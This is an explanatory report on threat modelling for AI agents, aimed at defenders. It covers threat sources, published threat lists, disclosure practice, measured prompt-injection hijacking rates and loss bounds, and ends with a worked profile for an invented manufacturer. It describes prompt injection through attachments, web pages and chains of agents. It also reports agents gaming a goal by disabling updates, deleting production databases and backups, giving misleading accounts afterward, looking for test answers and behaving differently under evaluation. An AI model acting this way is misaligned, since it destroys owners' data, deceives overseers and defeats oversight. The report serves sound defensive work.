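Outsiders have no account with the company, or only a customer's account. To attack, they may need only a way to put text where an agent will read it. The access field should therefore name the channel, such as an attachment, a web page or a tool's reply, because the company can close or filter each channel separately.

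Insiders use their legitimate access to do harm. ASD gives the example of an agent that installs security updates and can write to any file. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to install an update and also to delete the firewall's logs. The agent does both because its own permissions allow it. ASD advises holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it.

A supplier's software, or another company's agent, can cause harm that its owner never intended. In another of ASD's scenarios, a company buys a scheduling component and adds it to its customer support agent without properly reviewing the component's permissions. An intruder takes over the component. The agent keeps relying on permission decisions that it stored at start-up, and the intruder reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds. In this case the statement should name the component as the source,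 since the company can isolate or remove it without knowing who controls it. Some attackers also pose as suppliers by publishing malicious tools under names close to those of real ones, a practice called squatting.

Legitimate users make mistakes too. They send a request to the wrong place or describe a task ambiguously, and managers give a calendar assistant access to everyone's meetings when it needs only one person's. Since there is no attacker to keep out, the useful protections are narrow default permissions, a confirmation step and a way to undo the action.

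Finally, an agent may misjudge how to pursue a legitimate goal. ASD gives the example of an agent that is told to keep a system running as much as possible and turns off security updates because they require restarts. This is specification gaming, in which an agent satisfies the literal wording of its goal but defeats its purpose. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) connects the gym-booking case to the same risk. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) describes a Replit coding agent that invented a maintenance task for itself, deleted a production database and then gave misleading answers about it.

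A misjudged goal can be hard to tell from prompt injection, since both end with an agent doing something its owner did not want. The source is whoever planted the goal in text the agent read, or the agent itself if it worked the goal out alone. The team does not have to guess which is more likely, but it should write two statements wherever the protections differ. For example, a cap on messages limits the harm in both cases, while a filter for hostile text helps only when someone has planted some.

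Ordinary faults belong in the profile alongside these five sources. One of ASD's scenarios begins with a small flaw in the code that passes work between agents. The agents keep replanning and handing each other unclear tasks until the system runs short of resources, with no attacker involved at that stage.

### What the published lists contribute

A team that works only from its own assets will miss threats that none of its members have encountered. Five published lists can help it find them.

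Two of them come from OWASP, a non-profit community that publishes free guidance on software security. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), now in version 1.1, describes 17 threats, T1 to T17. It concentrates on threats that are new or take a new form in agents, and refers readers to other guides for the rest. It groups threats under questions about the agent, such as whether the agent works out its own steps and whether it relies on stored memory, and a team that answers "no" to a question can skip most of that group. It follows no single method, because methods can put newcomers off.

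The other OWASP list is the *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, which OWASP (2025) published on 9 December 2025 after working with more than 100 experts. Its entries are goal hijack (ASI01), tool misuse (ASI02), identity and privilege abuse (ASI03), supply chain vulnerabilities (ASI04), unexpected code execution (ASI05), memory and context poisoning (ASI06), insecure communication between agents (ASI07), cascading failures (ASI08), exploitation of people's trust in agents (ASI09) and rogue agents (ASI10). The list is short enough for a team to discuss with executives.

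*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, the announcement by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, names a real case for six of the ten entries, such as EchoLeak for goal hijack. It names none for the other four, which include identity and privilege abuse. The announcement therefore provides little evidence of how common any of these threats is.

MAESTRO covers more of the surrounding technology. Huang's seven layers, from the bottom up, are foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment and infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the agent ecosystem. A team that thinks only about the agent could easily miss some threats in the middle layers, such as an attacker feeding false data into a monitoring system to hide an incident. Huang lists 13 threats for the top layer alone, including impersonation, tampering with a registry of agents, and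 fake reviews that promote a malicious agent.

MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, maintains *ATLAS* (2026), a public knowledge base of attacks on AI systems. ATLAS groups techniques under 16 tactics, which are attackers' aims, such as stealing passwords or gaining higher permissions. It also grades each technique's maturity as feasible, demonstrated or realised, so a defender can separate attacks seen only in research from those seen in real incidents. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that a continuing project with 16 companies finished a phase in April that added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. MITRE now updates ATLAS every month.

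MITRE (2026) also used ATLAS to study OpenClaw, the agent software from the two-week experiment. It mapped attack patterns to ATLAS and looked for chokepoints, the techniques that attackers rely on. The utility can do something similar with its own profile. If five statements have "can attach files to a message" in the access field, one protection on attaching files would address all five.

The fifth list is the joint guidance *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which CISA (2026) released on 1 May with ASD, the National Security Agency and the cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Its five categories (privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability) are too broad to serve as threat statements. But they can cover harm that involves no attacker, and each comes with a worked scenario that a team can adapt.

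The next table matches the assets in the register to the closest entries in four of the lists. The table omits ATLAS because one of its tactics can apply to several assets. For example, an attacker trying to get data out of a network may be after credentials, memory or customers' bills.

| Asset | Threat to look for | OWASP threat list | Top 10 | MAESTRO layer | Joint guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
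| Identity | Someone acts under the agent's name | T9 | ASI03 | 7 | Privilege |
| Ownership record | The record is false or out of date, or someone changes it without permission | No entry | No entry | 7, for deliberate changes | Accountability, in part |
| Delegated authority | The agent uses a permission for someone who lacks it | T3, T14 | ASI03 | 7 | Privilege |
| Credentials | Someone steals or reuses a key | T9 | ASI03 | 7 | Privilege |
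| Instructions and goals | Someone redirects the agent, or it misjudges its goal | T6, T7 | ASI01, ASI10 | 7 | Behaviour |
| Memory | False notes affect later work | T1, T5 | ASI06 | 2 | Structure |
| Data | Private data reaches the wrong reader | T2 | ASI01, ASI02 | 2 | Structure |
| Tools | Someone misuses, imitates or tampers with a tool | T2, T11, T16, T17 | ASI02, ASI04, ASI05 | 3, 7 | Structure, design |
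| Money and physical effects | The agent pays or acts when it should not | T2, T7 | ASI02, ASI08 | 7 | Privilege, behaviour |
| Logs | Nobody can establish who did what | T8 | ASI03, in part | 5, 7 | Accountability |
| Human attention | Requests overwhelm or mislead reviewers | T10, T15 | ASI09 | 7, in part | Accountability |
| Interests of outsiders | The agent harms someone who never dealt with it | T7, in part | ASI10, in part | 6, in part | Behaviour, in part |

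### Gaps and disagreements

The ownership record has the weakest coverage in the table. Neither OWASP list gives it an entry. Huang includes tampering with a registry of agents, which covers an intruder who rewrites an entry but not an entry that becomes outdated when a manager changes jobs. The accountability category in the joint guidance is mostly about working out which component caused an error. The lists do address attribution. OWASP's T8 concerns actions that nobody can trace, and PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI03* explains that an agent without its own managed identity acts in an "attribution gap". But tracing an action to an agent does not identify who answers for that agent, so the utility will have to write its ownership statements with little help from these sources.

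The Top 10 also combines identity, credentials and delegated authority in one entry, ASI03. A team could give every agent its own key, mark ASI03 as finished and still have a confused deputy problem. OWASP's longer list separates weak permissions (T3) from false or stolen identities (T9). Under T9, OWASP warns that someone who steals a lasting agent identity, such as one from Microsoft Entra, can use it directly with other systems and bypass any restrictions that apply in the agent's conversations.

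The lists differ most on agents that go wrong without an attacker. In the OWASP threat list, a rogue agent (T13) is malicious or compromised, while misaligned behaviour (T7) arises without direct malicious input. Yet the same document's longer description of T7 begins with attackers who exploit prompt injection. Sotiropoulos defines rogue agents in the Top 10 as compromised or malicious, then illustrates them with the Replit case, which involved no attacker. A threat statement avoids the problem because it has a separate field for the source, where the utility can write "the complaints agent, trying to get faster replies" without choosing between the labels.

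Neither OWASP list has a separate entry for ordinary user mistakes. The closest entries, T15 and ASI09, cover attackers who exploit people's trust in an agent. ATLAS describes each of its 16 tactics as something an adversary is trying to do. A team that relied on these three lists alone would include many attackers in its profile but overlook problems such as a calendar assistant that can read everyone's meetings.

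ASD and its partners recommend both OWASP and ATLAS for threat modelling, but warn that existing lists concentrate on language models and may miss threats specific to agents. That criticism still holds for ownership records, but it was partly out of date when they published it. In making it, they cited OWASP's 2025 list for language model applications, although OWASP's agentic Top 10 was almost five months old by then and appears in the guidance's reading list. ATLAS had also just expanded its coverage of agents.

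These lists change often enough that a profile should give the version beside any code it uses. OWASP's threat list, for example, refers to the 2025 edition of the language model list, which now has a 2026 edition.

The best time to consult the threat lists is after the team has written statements from its own register. A company that began by copying 17 threats for each of 40 agents would have 680 entries, many of them irrelevant. If it writes its own statements first, it can check the lists for threats it missed and, for each one, either add a statement or note why the threat does not apply.

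### Enough detail to choose a protection

A detail belongs in the profile if leaving it out would change the choice of protection. The profile should mention that customers can attach files, because the utility could stop accepting attachments. It can leave out the wording of a hostile instruction, since the wording wouldn't affect the decision.

Testers need more detail because they have to reproduce the attack to check that a protection works, and repeat the test whenever the provider changes the model. Their records need to include the exact inputs, steps and settings. The utility can store these separately under the statement's reference number, where only the testers and the engineers fixing the fault can open them.

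The agents should have no access to the test records either. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were looking for the answers to their own test, and ASD warns that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation.

The profile needs some protection too, because it lists the company's most valuable assets and the routes to them. But it becomes useless if too few people can read it. For example, the head of billing cannot act on a statement about refunds that only the security team has seen.

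### What to publish

Whether to publish attack details outside the company is a harder question. One argument for publishing is that secrecy weakens defence, because attackers can find a weakness for themselves, while a company that has never heard of it has no reason to look. Publication also lets others check a claim and build on it. Kodathala could turn incidents from the two-week experiment into a repeatable test of 15 models because Shapira and colleagues had described the incidents publicly. ATLAS also depends on contributions. Secrecy also tends to favour large companies, which hear about new attacks through private contacts that a small utility does not have.

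The opposing argument is that published procedures save attackers work. ATLAS itself supports this, since MITRE lists searching for published research on AI vulnerabilities as an attacker's technique and notes that attackers look for ready-made implementations as well as papers. Research papers often describe a method in enough detail for others, including attackers, to reproduce it. The risk may be greater for agents than for ordinary software. A published flaw in a web server becomes much less useful to attackers once people install the fix, but nobody has a complete fix for prompt injection, so a working procedure may stay useful for much longer and against many products.

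Neither argument is backed by measurements. MITRE grades searching for published vulnerability research as "demonstrated", one step below "realised", the grade for techniques seen in real attacks. The grade supports the idea that attackers can benefit from publication, but it does not show how many attacks publication causes or prevents.

The two sides are also partly talking about different information. Most defenders need to know the source, access, asset and consequence, which a threat statement contains, while attackers gain most from the procedure. The conflict is sharpest over testing, because a warning without the procedure is hard to verify, and a product's maker can dismiss a report that nobody else can reproduce.

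Disclosure practice handles this conflict by controlling when details are released and to whom. Under coordinated disclosure, the usual approach for ordinary software, whoever finds a flaw tells the maker privately, allows time for a fix, and then publishes the details. ASD and its partners advise organisations to share "actionable intelligence" with trusted partners, and they also want evaluation findings shared across the field.

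Organisations are much more open about well-known attacks. Cunningham and Dotter report that MITRE plans to release code that imitates attacks on AI systems, so that defenders can test their own. The first scenarios include prompt injection against company chatbots. OWASP publishes sample agents with deliberate weaknesses. Both go well beyond what a planning document needs, but there is a reasonable case for them because the attacks are widely known and a sample agent lets people practise without exposing a real company's system.

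A new flaw in a named product deserves more caution. The finder can give the maker the full procedure and, if customers are at risk in the meantime, tell them which access to restrict. If no complete fix exists, the finder should base the date for publishing details on when owners can apply some protection, such as turning off one tool. If the maker does not respond, the finder can still publish the threat statement and the protection without the attack steps.

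Suppose the utility discovers that the payment processor's agent sometimes refunds the wrong customer. It should send the processor its full test records through a private channel. The processor's other clients need only be told which requests are unsafe and advised to approve refunds by hand until the processor fixes the fault.

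## How should a defender decide which risks matter most?

Anywhere Gas and Electric will have more threat statements than it can act on at once, so it needs a way to rank them. The usual measure is expected loss:

expected loss = likelihood × impact

In an invented example, the utility has a 20% chance each year of losing $5,000 to mistaken refunds and a 1% chance of losing $2 million because an agent leaks customers' bank statements. The expected losses are $1,000 and $20,000 a year, so the leak ranks first, even though it probably won't happen in the next decade.

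The utility can estimate the 20% by counting its mistaken refunds, but the 1% is a guess because no company has a century of records about agents. If the true figure is 0.04%, the expected loss from the leak falls to $800 and the ranking reverses. The two risks are equal at 0.05%, so the team only has to judge whether a leak would happen more often than once in 2,000 years, which is easier than choosing an exact figure.

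A team shouldn't drop a severe risk just because its guesses about the likelihood vary widely. If the team thinks 0.04% and 2% are equally plausible, it should use the average, 1.02%, and the leak stays first at about $20,400. The team should use the low figure, which reverses the ranking, only if it has a reason to think that figure is more likely.

Expected loss is also the same for a 1% chance of losing $2 million as for a certain loss of $20,000. A company that could not survive losing $2 million should rank that risk higher than its expected loss alone would place it. The impact figure also has to include what customers and outsiders would lose, as the asset ranking does.

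### Many chances to fail

An agent may face the same threat many times. If each exposure has a probability *p* of causing a failure, and the exposures are independent, the chance of at least one failure in *n* exposures is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 1% and *n* = 200, this is about 87%. For prompt injection, *n* is the number of hostile messages, not the billing agent's 1,000 daily requests.

Exposures are independent when the result of one gives no information about the next. Repeated attacks on agents do not behave that way. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, tried five kinds of attack 25 times each in CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. VentureBeat and Anthropic give figures for longer series of attempts on two Claude models:

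| Test | Success on one attempt | Success after repeated attempts | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 80% after 25 | Over 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer screen | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Over 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 writing code | 9.3% | 31 of 40 scenarios after 200 | Over 99.9% |

This is probably because attacks succeed almost every time in some scenarios and almost never in others, so further attempts raise the success rate less than the formula predicts.

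The formula therefore overstates the chance of at least one failure, but failures tend to occur together. In the extreme case, there is a 1% chance that the billing agent has a flaw that makes it fail on all 200 hostile messages, and otherwise it fails on none. The chance of any failure is then 1% instead of 87%, but the average number of failures is still two. The utility might have no trouble for years and then pay 200 bad refunds in a day. A cap on total refunds helps much more against that pattern than against occasional single losses.

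Bunching also weakens some security claims, because a vendor that has tested its agent against thousands of successful attacks may have tested it against far fewer weaknesses. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment with two automated attack tools, one of which found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. Researchers retrained a small model on each collection, then tried new attacks on 40 tasks that were known weak spots. At worst, the model trained on the larger collection failed on 19 tasks and the other on 11. The researchers think the larger collection consisted mostly of rewordings of a few tricks.

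A second model does not provide an independent check either. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked seven models on the same 1,024 tasks, adapting the attacks to each model. The most resistant model, Claude Sonnet 5, failed on about 314 tasks, and the other six all failed on 284 of those. If the utility used a second model to check the first, both might well fail on the same tasks.

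### How often do attackers succeed?

CAISI uses the term "agent hijacking" for indirect prompt injection that makes an agent take harmful actions. Measured hijacking rates vary greatly, mainly because attackers get different amounts of help in different tests.

In CAISI's figures from January 2025, the strongest attack in an existing test suite succeeded 11% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed attacks for that model, and the strongest succeeded 81% of the time on tasks they had held back.

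The largest recent test was a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan with the US and UK institutes and several AI companies. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that 464 people made roughly 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried it out and also concealed it from the user in its final reply. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* stresses that at least one attack succeeded against every model, but that the models differed sharply in how vulnerable they were.

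Two tests from October 2026 add figures for newer agents. Chen and colleagues took hostile text, mostly from real websites, and rewrote it up to 63 times using feedback from the target. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) tested two coding agents on 30 standard cases.

| Date | Test | Fixed attacks, or rate per attempt | After adapting or repeating |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | CAISI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11% | 81% with tailored attacks |
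| March 2026 | Dziemian and colleagues, 13 models | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5) to 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Not reported as a rate |
| September 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1, mixed tasks | 0.1% | 1.0% within 15 attempts |
| September 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1, coding | 9.3% | 31 of 40 scenarios within 200 attempts |
| October 2026 | Chen and colleagues, seven models | 0.5% to 4.0% | 31% to 95% within 64 attempts |
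| October 2026 | *AutoRedClaw*, two coding agents | 17% (Claude Code) and 23% (Codex) | Not measured |

The two rows for Claude Fable 5.1 show how much the success of attacks depends on the attacker. The first test used 1,804 attacks that Gray Swan had selected from its competitions, and in the coding scenarios 0.3% succeeded within 15 attempts. The second used an automated attacker that Gray Swan had trained on the same 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models. This attacker succeeded in 31 scenarios, or 18 when software screened incoming text for hidden instructions.

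Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on an agent's single-turn vulnerability, because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. But the rates are not an upper bound for more skilled attackers, because they count every failed experiment by every participant. When the researchers reran a selection of successful attacks, 2.5% worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and 53% on Qwen3 VL 235B. The gap between the overall rate and the rate for reused attacks was wider in an earlier competition, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). Just over 3% of its 1.8 million attacks succeeded, but the attacks in a benchmark built from them succeeded nearly every time.

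Comparisons between companies need caution too. On the 1,804 fixed attacks, Anthropic reports an attack success rate within 15 attempts of 9.2% for the best rival model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, and between 24% and 53% for most of the others. Gray Swan ran the test, but Anthropic was comparing its own product with its competitors'. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also warns against close comparisons in tests with Gray Swan's automated attacker, because Gray Swan trained the attacker against Claude models.

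The utility can't take its own *p* from any of these rows, because it doesn't know who will attack or how many attempts they will make. It can still use the rates to choose between models that faced the same test, and to reject any plan that works only if nobody hijacks the agent.

A defender should also use the attack success rate that matches the consequence in its threat statement. Claude Sonnet 5 gave the attacker's answer in 41% of the tasks where that was the goal, but changed a file, message or setting in only 8% of the tasks that required it. For the billing agent, the first result roughly corresponds to misinforming a customer and the second to paying out money.

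### Start from the damage

When a likelihood is this uncertain, the defender can start from the consequences. They can assume that someone has already misled the agent, then ask what the agent could reach, whether anyone could undo the result, and how soon someone would notice.

The asset register already shows what each agent can reach. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* lists the four faults that the company's testers found most often in agents they could exploit: anyone on the internal network could use the agent, its tools could run arbitrary code, it could contact any outside address, or it could read passwords and keys in plain text. Each fault increases what an attacker gains from one successful attack, and the utility can fix all four without estimating how likely an attack is.

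Whether anyone can undo an attack's result often matters more than how common the attack is. CAISI argues that a hijacked agent sending out a large amount of a user's data deserves serious attention, even if that attack succeeds much less often than one that makes the agent send a harmless e-mail. Customers' data also sits above their money in the asset ranking because its loss is harder to reverse.

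Detection is often slow. In the competition, successful attacks usually left no trace in the agent's final reply, which may be all the user reads. Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026) covers the AI Risk Quadrant, a review of 100 commercial and public agents. According to the review, 38% of the agents could complete irreversible actions before any monitoring was likely to react. For those agents, better alerts would shorten an investigation but not prevent the loss.

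For money, the answers give a limit that needs no likelihood at all:

loss ≤ daily limit × days until detection and shutdown

Suppose the billing agent can refund at most $8,000 a day in total. If staff compare refunds with bills once a week and need another day to shut the agent down, the utility could lose eight days of refunds, or $64,000. If they compare them every night and can stop the agent the next day, bad refunds could fall on two calendar days, and the utility could lose up to $16,000. If detection took 54 days, as it may have done in the Medicare breach, the utility could lose up to $432,000.

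The bound holds only if the daily limit, like a delegated budget, applies to a shared running total across every agent and key that can pay refunds. The processor's $200 limit on each refund doesn't cap the total, because 500 refunds of $200 come to $100,000. The number of days must also be the worst case, including weekends and holidays, and shutdown must stop refunds that are already in a queue.

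The same arithmetic works for records. If the agent can open at most 1,000 accounts a day and staff could take eight days to stop it, at most 8,000 customers' details are at risk. The utility cannot easily convert that into dollars, but halving either the daily limit or the time to stop the agent would halve the exposure.

A team that ranked risks only by their consequences would remove tools that customers need, because nearly any useful agent could do something terrible if someone misled it completely. Likelihood still matters for choosing between threats with similar worst cases. It also matters for ordinary faults, whose frequency the utility can measure by running the agent many times. That measurement is a weaker guide to deliberate attacks, because an attacker chooses the time and the target and can keep trying until something works.

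### Private data, untrusted content and outside communication

A team can apply this reasoning in minutes using a rule of thumb from Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection". *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) warns against giving one agent all three of the following: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. Willison argues that the untrusted content can carry an instruction to steal the private data, which the agent can then send to the attacker through the outside channel. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft.

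Willison does not think filters are an adequate substitute. Vendors often advertise that their filters catch 95% of attacks, which he calls "very much a failing grade" in web security. Companies that fixed products with this flaw usually did so by closing the outside channel.

Meta turned the idea into the Agents Rule of Two. According to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026), an agent may have two of the three features without human approval, but needs approval to combine all three.

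The main difficulty with the rule is that almost every useful agent breaks it. In the AI Risk Quadrant review, 98 of the 100 agents combined all three features. The rule therefore cannot help a company decide which agent to deal with first. It can still help with design, because it identifies three places where the team could block an attack.

The rule also addresses only theft. An agent with no outside channel could still follow a hidden instruction to delete the refund log or alter a customer's balance. The exception for human approval depends on careful review, which an approver overwhelmed by requests may not provide.

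The billing agent has all three features, since it reads accounts and attachments and writes to customers. The utility can narrow them without losing the service. A token limited to the signed-in customer's account keeps other customers' data out of reach. If ordinary code also sends replies only to that customer, a hidden instruction in her attachment cannot make the agent send her data to a stranger. The instruction could still trigger a refund, so the daily limit has to stay.

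### When failures spread

An agent's reach also includes the actions other agents take based on its messages. Help Net Security's *Enterprises are racing to secure agentic AI deployments* (2026), which covers a report by the networking company Cisco, gives the example of a compromised research agent that hides instructions in its output. A financial agent reads the output and makes trades that nobody intended.

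A company's own agents can cause an outage without any attacker. Sotiropoulos describes a monitoring agent that mistakes ordinary network traffic for an attack. Other agents treat its alert as fact and start isolating networks and shutting down services.

A defender can work out the wider reach by following the messages:

total reach of an agent = its own reach + the total reach of every agent that acts on its messages

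Suppose the utility's complaints agent reads suppliers' websites and cannot spend money. It sends notes to the billing agent, which can request refunds from the payment processor's agent. The complaints agent looks harmless on its own, but by following its messages, the team can see that it could influence refunds up to the full daily limit.

A longer chain makes that loss less likely but no smaller. If a hostile website misled the complaints agent 10% of the time, and each of the next two agents acted on the hidden instruction half the time, 2.5% of attempts would end in a bad refund. Each of those refunds would still cost as much as one caused by a direct attack on the billing agent. The figures are invented, and multiplying them assumes that the agents fail independently, which may well be untrue if they share a model.

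A receiving agent's software can break the chain by checking the request against something the sender cannot influence. The processor's software could confirm that the customer made the payment, that nobody has already refunded it and that the refund is no larger than the payment. Sotiropoulos also recommends limiting how often agents can act and separating groups of agents. Shutdown plans need to cover the whole chain, because stopping the complaints agent does not cancel the instructions it has already passed on.

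The hijacking rates above are little help in judging these threats, since most of those tests measure one agent over a short task. Chu found that threats that develop slowly across groups of agents, their suppliers and their oversight made up only 6.3% of the entries in a survey of research up to April 2026, although Chu judged them the most severe. None of the benchmarks in the survey tested attacks that build up over several sessions. A low hijacking rate for a single agent is therefore weak evidence about the risk to a group of agents that share notes for months.

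### Do risk matrices and scores help?

Many companies rank risks with a matrix, a grid with bands of likelihood on one axis and bands of impact on the other. It is quick to use, and executives can read it without training. The main criticism is that the bands discard information needed to rank the risks.

Suppose "low" likelihood means under 5% a year and "medium" means 5% to 25%, while "medium" impact covers $10,000 to $1 million. Consider two risks:

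| Risk | Likelihood | Impact | Matrix rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6% (medium) | $11,000 (medium) | Medium–medium | $660 |
| B | 4% (low) | $900,000 (medium) | Low–medium | $36,000 |

The matrix ranks A above B, although B's expected loss is about 55 times larger. Two risks in the same box can also differ by a factor of a hundred. Multiplying the band numbers, as some companies do, makes the result look more exact but doesn't recover the information lost by grouping values into bands.

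Supporters of the risk matrix can fairly object that a dollar figure based on a guessed likelihood is no more reliable, so the estimate should make the guess visible. "Between $800 and $40,000 a year, depending on how often this happens" shows a manager both the possible loss and the uncertainty, which a yellow square on the matrix does not.

The AI Risk Quadrant improves on a simple matrix by separately scoring how many ways attackers can get in, how much damage they could do and how good the defences are. The damage score is close to the reasoning from consequences above. But the method still sorts its results into discrete categories. Also, 83% of the defences that companies claimed had no independent verification. The project lead says the method rewards vendors for being open, so a better score may partly reflect better documentation.

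OWASP has a scoring scheme for agents called AIVSS (AI Vulnerability Scoring System), which Sotiropoulos lists among the standards that the agentic Top 10 connects to. A shared scheme can help people grade a weakness consistently, which a matrix with vague labels does not. But it only partly answers the criticism of matrices, because the loss from the same faulty component depends on each company's refund limit, the accounts its agent can open and how quickly its staff would notice. Unless a score includes those facts, two companies could get the same score and face very different losses.

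A weakness that scores 8 also doesn't necessarily have twice the expected loss of one that scores 4. Sotiropoulos doesn't compare the scores with the cost of later incidents, which would be needed to show that they track losses. The utility could reasonably use AIVSS to decide which of a supplier's faults to fix first, but it should use its own limits and detection times to decide whether a leak or a bad refund matters more.

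## What does a finished threat profile look like?

Tarn Pumps is an invented manufacturer with 400 employees and about 120 suppliers. An AI agent does most of its routine buying. The agent reads suppliers' e-mails in a purchasing mailbox, compares their quotes and places orders through the company's ordering system. One supplier, Corrie Bearings (also invented), uses its own agent for sales, so the two agents haggle over bearings by text. On an average working day, Tarn's agent places 25 orders worth $9,000 in total.

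The profile covers every step from a supplier's message to an accepted order. It leaves out invoice payment, which the accounts team handles later. Suppliers write to the purchasing mailbox when their details change, so the profile does include the supplier records, where the accounts team looks up which bank account to pay. The head of purchasing is accountable for the agent, and the IT desk can shut it down at any hour.

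| Party | Part in the case | What crosses the trust boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers' staff | Send quotes by e-mail | Text and attachments that anyone could have written |
| Corrie's sales agent | Negotiates for Corrie, which owns it | Text from software that Tarn cannot inspect |
| Three buyers | Ask for orders and approve unusual ones | Requests from people with the right to buy |
| Other employees | Ask when deliveries will arrive | Requests from people without that right |
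| The model's provider | Runs the model | Everything the agent reads, including quotes |
| The ordering system | Places orders and logs them | Order requests made with the agent's credential |

The agent's notes about suppliers add one more boundary, between today's e-mails and next month's orders.

### Assumptions

The team writes down what it is relying on, so that someone can object:

- The agent can spend money only through the ordering system.
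- The ordering system applies its rules correctly, whatever the agent asks for.
- The provider keeps Tarn's text confidential, as its contract requires.
- Anyone could have written any e-mail, and Corrie's agent could be honest, mistaken or under someone else's control.
- A buyer who reviews the agent's orders will recognise most of the bad ones.

Tarn has some work to do before the first assumption is true. *Back to the Future*, a NIST blog post about identity for agents, warns that an agent may find orphaned credentials and use them to gain more access, even when its own permissions are narrow. A purchasing mailbox probably contains old card numbers and passwords, so Tarn should find and delete them before the agent starts reading. The last assumption is the weakest, since it depends on a person's attention.

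### Eight assets, in order

Tarn ranks three assets that are valuable in themselves, then five that protect them.

| Rank | Asset | Who bears the loss | Reason for the rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Purchasing money | Tarn | An accepted order may be binding |
| 2 | Supply of parts | Tarn and its customers | One missing seal can stop assembly |
| 3 | Suppliers' confidential quotes | The suppliers, then Tarn | Nobody can take back a leaked price |
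| 4 | Supplier records | Tarn and the supplier | They decide where every payment goes |
| 5 | Authority to order | Tarn | It decides whose wishes the agent carries out |
| 6 | The agent's credential | Tarn | Whoever holds it can order as the agent |
| 7 | The ownership record | Tarn and anyone the agent harms | Staff need it to stop the agent |
| 8 | The order log | Tarn and its suppliers | It settles disputes after a loss |

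Tarn ranks quotes third because most of them go out of date within a month. They could reasonably go first, since leaking one is the hardest loss to reverse, and a defence contractor might choose differently from Tarn. Tarn leaves the buyers' attention off the list because, like the utility, it can pause its agent.

### Eight threat statements

Each statement gets a short name, which is easier to use in a meeting than a number.

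| Threat | Source | Access | Asset | Property lost | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted order | Someone using a supplier's e-mail account | Can write to the purchasing mailbox | Purchasing money | Integrity | Tarn pays for parts it does not need |
| Wrong part | The agent, trying to cut costs | Can choose between quotes | Supply of parts | Availability | Assembly stops and customers wait |
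| Leaked quote | Corrie's sales agent | Can exchange messages with Tarn's agent | Other suppliers' quotes | Confidentiality | Corrie learns how little it needs to discount |
| False bank details | An outsider posing as a supplier | Can write to the purchasing mailbox | Supplier records | Authenticity | Payment for real goods goes to a thief |
| Borrowed authority | An employee with no right to buy | Can send the agent requests | Authority to order | Authenticity | The agent buys something no buyer wanted |
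| Stolen key | An intruder on Tarn's network | Can read files on the agent's server | The agent's credential | Confidentiality | The intruder orders in the agent's name |
| Missing owner | A head of purchasing who changes jobs | Can leave the register out of date | The ownership record | Integrity | Alerts go unread while a faulty agent keeps buying |
| Altered log | The agent, tidying up after an error | Can edit the log | The order log | Integrity | Tarn cannot show which orders to dispute |

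Agents have destroyed records while trying to fix a problem, so the last statement is less far-fetched than it may look. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* describes a case at PocketOS, which makes software for automotive businesses. In May, an agent found mismatched credentials during a routine task and responded by deleting the company's production database and its backups. The chief executive said the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without asking anyone. For Tarn, this is a reason to keep copies of the log where the agent's credential does not work.

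### Two designs

Tarn's first plan was to let the agent use the account that the three buyers already share. That account can be used to commit $250,000 before anyone looks, because the finance team checks it only at the end of the month. The second plan gives the agent its own identity, limits it to $20,000 a day and requires staff to detect bad orders and shut the agent down within three days, so it could commit at most $60,000.

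| | Shared account | Separate identity |
|---|---|---|
| Name in the log | "Purchasing", whoever acted | The agent, and the employee who asked |
| Most it can commit | $250,000 | $60,000 |
| Other powers | Everything a buyer can do, including changing supplier records | Reading mail and quotes, and requesting orders |
| Effect of shutting it off | The buyers cannot order either | Only the agent stops |
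| Chance that a hostile e-mail misleads it | The same | The same |

In *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, Bradshaw (2026) imagines the first design going wrong. A team with a tight deadline puts a procurement assistant on an existing account with broad permissions. Two weeks later, auditors find that the assistant has placed orders without competition, renewed contracts at outdated prices and changed suppliers' bank details during a data "fix". The case shows how one convenient decision could lead to several of the threats in Tarn's table, but because it is hypothetical, it doesn't show how often this happens.

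A two-week delay would also reverse the comparison between Tarn's designs. At $20,000 a day, the total under the separate identity would pass $250,000 on the thirteenth day. A daily limit is safer than a fixed ceiling only if someone checks before the total exceeds that ceiling.

Tarn therefore builds the three days into the ordering system. The agent may order for three calendar days after a buyer's last completed review, counting the day of the review. After a review on Friday, it can order until Sunday night, then must wait for the next review. If Monday is a public holiday, it waits until Tuesday.

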